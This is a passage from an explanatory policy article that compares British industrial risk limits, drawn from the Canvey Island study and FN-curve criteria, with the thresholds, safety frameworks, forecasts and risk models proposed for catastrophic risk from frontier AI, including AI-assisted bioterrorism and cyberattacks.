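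None of these figures limits the risk of accidents that kill many people, and a limit on individual risk can't replace a limit on catastrophes. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's own risk from it would also be 1 in 10,000, which is at the individual limit. A 1 in a million chance of extinction each year would count as broadly acceptable. If HSE's 2001 limit on multiple deaths were extended along its slope to 8 billion people, it would allow a chance of only about 1 in 800 billion a year, though HSE never meant it to be extended that far.

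No AI proposal appears to name Canvey or to use HSE's 2001 limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, even though Koessler and colleagues cite the document that contains it. They do report another limit that seems to derive from Canvey. Citing a 2020 survey from Sandia National Laboratories, they say that Britain's Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, considered a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths unacceptable when transporting dangerous substances. The 1991 criterion line gives the same figure, since it sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 for 500 deaths and halves it for 1,000. If that line is the source, the one Canvey-based number in the AI literature is ten times more lenient than HSE's 2001 limit.

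### Numbers for catastrophe and extinction

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) suggested numerical thresholds three months before Koessler and colleagues' paper. It reviewed the policy of the AI developer Anthropic, which defined a catastrophe as 1,000 or more deaths and sorted models into "AI safety levels" (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. A 2016 survey of other industries had found that the highest tolerable chance of an event on this scale ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. *Responsible Scaling* "very tentatively" suggested setting the threshold for ASL-4, then the highest level, in a similar range, and the threshold for ASL-3 about a hundred times lower.

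These thresholds apply to a model's risk before any safeguards, whereas HSE's limit applies to a site with its protections in place. A model that crosses a threshold therefore needs stronger protection but isn't necessarily intolerable. Anthropic's draft threshold for ASL-4 was still much looser than the suggested range. It allowed the risk from AI misuse to grow as large as the risk from misuse without AI. The paper estimates that misuse without AI has about a 1 in 100 chance of causing a biological catastrophe each year.

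A range that spans a factor of a million gives a company very little guidance. The examples in the table, from Koessler and colleagues and from HSE's 2001 limit, differ by almost as much.

| Limit | Highest yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's 2001 limit, extended along its slope | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch nuclear industry | 1 in a billion |
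| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion |

Some of the spread may come from differences in what each limit covers. The Dutch limit is also low because it falls more steeply as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare under the Dutch limit, but only ten times as rare under the British one.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually state their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, which is the rule behind the British slope. Until then, they could describe the harm in words and attach a probability. Its example is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure only illustrates the format, but if the damage killed 50 people, it would be 500 times HSE's limit.

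Fewer proposals give a number for extinction risk. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects safety limits from fields such as bridge building and aviation. Its author argues that many people are comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far higher than regulators allow for a single death. The post does not give a maximum tolerable probability of extinction. It puts abundant caution ahead of perfectly calibrated estimates, and its author does not want regulation that produces "fake low probabilities".

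In a conversation that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, told her that he would have stopped the work if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been calculated at more than about three in a million. Max Tegmark and his students at MIT later named the "Compton constant" after him, but they use the term for an estimate of the probability that a race to build advanced AI ends with humans losing control, not for a limit on acceptable risk.

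### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could base these on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people would use the model, so the thresholds did not have to be numerical. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) addresses what such thresholds should contain. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it proposes thresholds for discrimination, deception and socioeconomic harm, among others. Neither a count of deaths nor a test of dangerous capabilities would capture most of these harms.

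By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria and found that none stated a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance either. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company said what yearly chance of such harm it would accept, so they had chosen a number of deaths (the N of an FN graph) but no frequency (the F).

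The scores, which ran from 8 to 34 per cent, deserve some caution because they come from staff at SaferAI, which helped one of the companies write its framework, and because they rate published commitments, not companies' practice. But the absence of a probability does not depend on the scoring. The industry says reliable estimates are too hard to produce. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement".

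Anthropic has since moved further from a fixed limit. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy's thresholds describe capabilities or uses, such as AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop weapons as deadly as COVID-19. Once AI reaches such a threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe, but the policy does not define "significantly" numerically. It requires published reports on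 the overall level of risk, and Anthropic says outside bodies should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

The law has not set a numerical limit on risk either. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a safety framework. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on capabilities, but they decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The figure of 50 resembles HSE's, but SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".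 The definition determines which risks a developer must address, but the law sets no annual probability above which a risk is intolerable.

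## Applying the Canvey method to frontier AI

HSE's 2001 limit on multiple deaths includes a yearly frequency, which AI thresholds lack, but it is set for much smaller accidents than the ones people fear from AI. HSE expected readers to extend the limit to other numbers of casualties and referred them to techniques for doing so.

### The limit at 100,000 deaths

On a slope of −1, the 2001 limit keeps frequency times deaths at 0.01. For accidents that kill 100,000 people or more, that gives

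$$F=\frac{0.01}{100{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{a year}$$

or one accident in ten million years. The 1991 line allows one in a million years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates of the chance of an event of this size. The respondents to a 2025 survey were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their answers under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The table compares the median expert's answers with the two British lines.

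| Assumption | Yearly chance | Multiple of the 2001 limit | Multiple of the 1991 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.3% | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| An LLM matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 125,000 | 12,500 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 40,000 | 4,000 |

Even the first row, which assumes no particular advance in AI, is 30,000 times over the limit. That suggests the comparison is flawed. HSE wrote the limit for one site, pipeline or railway line, while the forecast covers every laboratory and would-be attacker in the world.

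One way to allow for this is to add up the limits of many sites. The AI increase in the second row is 1.2 percentage points, which equals the combined allowance of 120,000 sites at the 2001 limit. The 1,400 or so British sites that HSE assessed would have a combined allowance of only 0.014 per cent a year. But Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, and if other countries had as many such sites per head, there would be roughly 165,000 worldwide, with a combined allowance of about 1.6 per cent. Whether the AI increase is tolerable therefore depends on the scale used, since it is far above the limit for one site but within the combined limit for the world. Using the world limit, however, gives AI as large an allowance as all the world's hazardous industry put together, which is hard to defend.

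The 1991 committee scaled its line up by tonnage of cargo, but Williamson wrote that the problem of judging national risks by local criteria was "not fully resolved". AI also has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Scaling by users, queries or computing power would produce different results, and none of these measures tracks the risk closely, since one attacker with access to one model might be enough.

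### Forecasts that missed in both directions

The institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists on a slightly wider question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3 per cent a year. But the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a factor of 200, compared with the factor of 10 that Dunster allowed for pessimism at Canvey. Even 0.005 per cent is 500 times the limit for a single site, so the disagreement doesn't affect that comparison, but it could decide the result of a comparison with a worldwide allowance.

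The survey's forecasters also predicted the outcome of a randomised trial, which allowed a rare check on their accuracy. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had LLMs from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the LLM group to complete the three main tasks. In fact, 6.6 per cent of the internet group and 5.2 per cent of the LLM group did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 per cent for the internet group and 40 per cent for the LLM group.

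*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pools the trial's tasks and estimates that LLMs made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial does not show that LLMs were useless. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is better evidence about forecasters than about the AI of late 2026.

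Participants in the first survey had made the opposite error. Most thought that no LLM would match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts thus underestimated how soon AI would achieve high test scores, while assuming too readily that it would help novices in a laboratory. Both errors affect a risk estimate, and they may not cancel out.

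The first panel put the risk at 1.5 per cent if an LLM passed that test. An LLM had passed by the time the second panel answered, yet that panel's median was still 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent once forecasters had seen the trial results. The panels were different, so the forecasts don't contradict each other, but the gap between them is a reason to be wary of using a conditional forecast to set a capability threshold in advance.

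### Models built on judgement

Two recent models break AI-assisted attacks into steps and estimate each step separately, as the Canvey team did with accidents.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The calculation has six inputs:

- how many people have various levels of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
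- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Before any new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The ranges are very wide. The 90 per cent interval for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so its lower end is the same as the central estimate without AI.

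Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 per cent before AI and 0.6 per cent after. AI multiplies the risk by about seven in Righetti's version, six in the reviewers' and five in the institute's first survey. These three results are close but not independent, because Righetti drew on the institute's survey data and the institute helped to run the review.

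Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack risk in six steps. They chose the attack scenarios and described each by four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They then estimated the risk with little or no AI, chose two standard tests (benchmarks) of hacking ability as indicators, and estimated how each factor would change as AI scored higher. Finally, they combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each uncertain range and records the total.

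Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, discussed their differences and estimated again. LLMs simulating experts produced estimates in large numbers. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The LLMs' totals were lower than the human experts' and less uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. The figures also cannot be plotted on an FN graph, because they measure economic damage per year.

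Industrial assessors often had thin data too. The 1991 study of explosives transport used about forty years of accident records, which contained one vehicle fire on the railways and four on the roads. It used twelve wartime V2 rocket attacks to work out how deadly a large blast would be. But a blast follows the same physics in any decade and ammonia drifts with the wind, whereas an attacker can pick the least protected target and change methods when a defence works.

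*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, sets out the difficulties. Benchmarks can indicate that an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records rarely show what AI contributed to an attack. Most risk models also represent a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt.

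A more technical problem is that most models treat their inputs as independent. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the next AI model has an even chance of being able to help with each. The chance that it can help with all four is 1 in 16 if the abilities are independent, but 1 in 2 if they always arrive together. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities do tend to rise together, but modelling the links takes a lot of work, because ten inputs have 45 pairs to consider.

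Incomplete coverage is the most serious problem with setting a limit. A model that includes only some of the ways to cause harm gives a lower bound on the total risk, which can show that the risk is above a limit but never that it is below one. The Canvey team also faced this problem, though it could at least walk round the sites and list the tanks. Nobody can test a model of AI catastrophes against past ones, because none has happened.

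### Extinction and ALARP

A different objection is that some AI risks are too severe for this arithmetic. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They propose using the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". They say the developer might choose to deploy the model anyway once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

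ALARP needs a finite figure for severity. If the severity were infinite, any reduction in the risk, however small, would be worth any sum of money, and no precaution could be disproportionate. At HSE's 2008 value of about £1.65 million per death, 8 billion deaths come to about £13,200 trillion. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a million would then be worth £13.2 billion a year, and a developer might have to spend up to ten times that. This would justify far more spending on safety than companies in most industries could consider.

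But ALARP only settles whether to take the next precaution. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and its developer has taken every known precaution. The developer has met the ALARP duty, because nothing practicable remains to be done, yet each person's risk is still ten times HSE's limit for members of the public. ALARP applies below the intolerable limit and does not set that limit. Withholding the model could count as one more precaution, but it would then have to be weighed against all the benefits forgone, and the developer would probably be the one estimating them.

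The criterion line does give a limit at any finite size. It also treats extinction less dramatically than one might expect. The average number of deaths a year is the area under the FN-curve, so extending a line of slope −1 from $N$ deaths to $10N$ adds

$$\int_N^{10N}\frac{0.01}{n}\,dn = 0.01\ln 10\approx 0.023$$

deaths a year, whatever $N$ is. The step from 100 deaths to 1,000 adds as much as the step from 100 million to a billion. Extending the 2001 limit from 1,000 deaths to all 8 billion people only raises the average toll from about 0.075 deaths a year to about 0.23.

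People who think extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, for example because it also prevents all future generations, would want a steeper line. With a slope of −2 through the same starting point of 50 deaths, the limit for 100,000 deaths becomes 1 in 20 billion a year, 2,000 times stricter. Each tenfold extension of the line then adds only a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before. For extinction, the limit would be about 1 in 128 billion billion a year. Nobody could use any of the methods described above to show that a model met this limit, or the limit of 1 in 800 billion a year that the gentler slope gives.

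### Who estimates and who decides

At Canvey, the regulator commissioned and published the estimates, and ministers decided what to do. An AI developer, by contrast, usually tests its own model, chooses its own threshold and decides whether the result is good enough. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar role in other industries, where a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, but British risk owners work under HSE's limits and inspections. The paper acknowledges that frontier AI still lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

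Some participants in the 2026 workshop wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models. They also warned against letting the same organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it. Another proposal was a central body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to combine independent models. But governments with an interest in low estimates have pressured that panel, and Jackson and colleagues expect AI developers to have similar incentives.

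Publishing the full reasoning behind a risk estimate is harder than it was in 1978. Righetti left out some of the reasoning about how attacks become epidemics because it was too sensitive, and offered to share more with certain decision-makers. The workshop also favoured giving trusted bodies more detail than the public. Restricting detail this way is sensible, but it prevents the people at risk from fully checking the estimate. On Canvey, one missing appendix made the local MP suspicious.

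No single organization is responsible for the total risk, either. The Canvey study covered all the companies in the area together, whereas a developer mostly assesses its own models. Adding up those assessments would not solve the problem, because an attacker can choose between models. If four out of five equally capable models refuse to help, the attacker can use the fifth, so the four careful developers may have reduced the total risk very little. Some of the best precautions are also outside developers' control, just as no company on Canvey could have built the island a second road. For example, the safeguards in the institute's survey included a legal duty on firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

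Applying HSE's limits to frontier AI also raises the question of consent. HSE based its upper limits on equity, to protect people who bear a risk mostly for the good of others, and its lower regions mainly on weighing costs against benefits. It described the choice of where to put the upper limits as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation". Canvey's residents could at least vote in national elections, but an epidemic would cross borders, and most of the people it might kill have no vote in the countries where the leading developers are based.

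### What a rough estimate can do

Estimates can still be useful despite these problems. The Canvey study identified real improvements even though its absolute figures were doubtful. Jackson and colleagues make the same argument for AI, that two models can give very different figures for total damage and still show that the same precaution would help most. In the institute's survey, the safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, about nine-tenths of the increase. Even if the true baseline were ten times lower, those safeguards might still be the right place to start.

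Publishing the numbers also shows people where they disagree. The second panel's forecasts moved noticeably closer together after its members saw the trial results and one another's answers. Righetti put the bioterrorism model online so that readers can try their own assumptions, which Canvey's residents could not do.

Useful precautions still need someone with the power to enforce them. HSE had legal powers to order improvements at Canvey, but the Forecasting Research Institute, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which produced these surveys and models, can only publish their findings and hope that developers or governments act on them.
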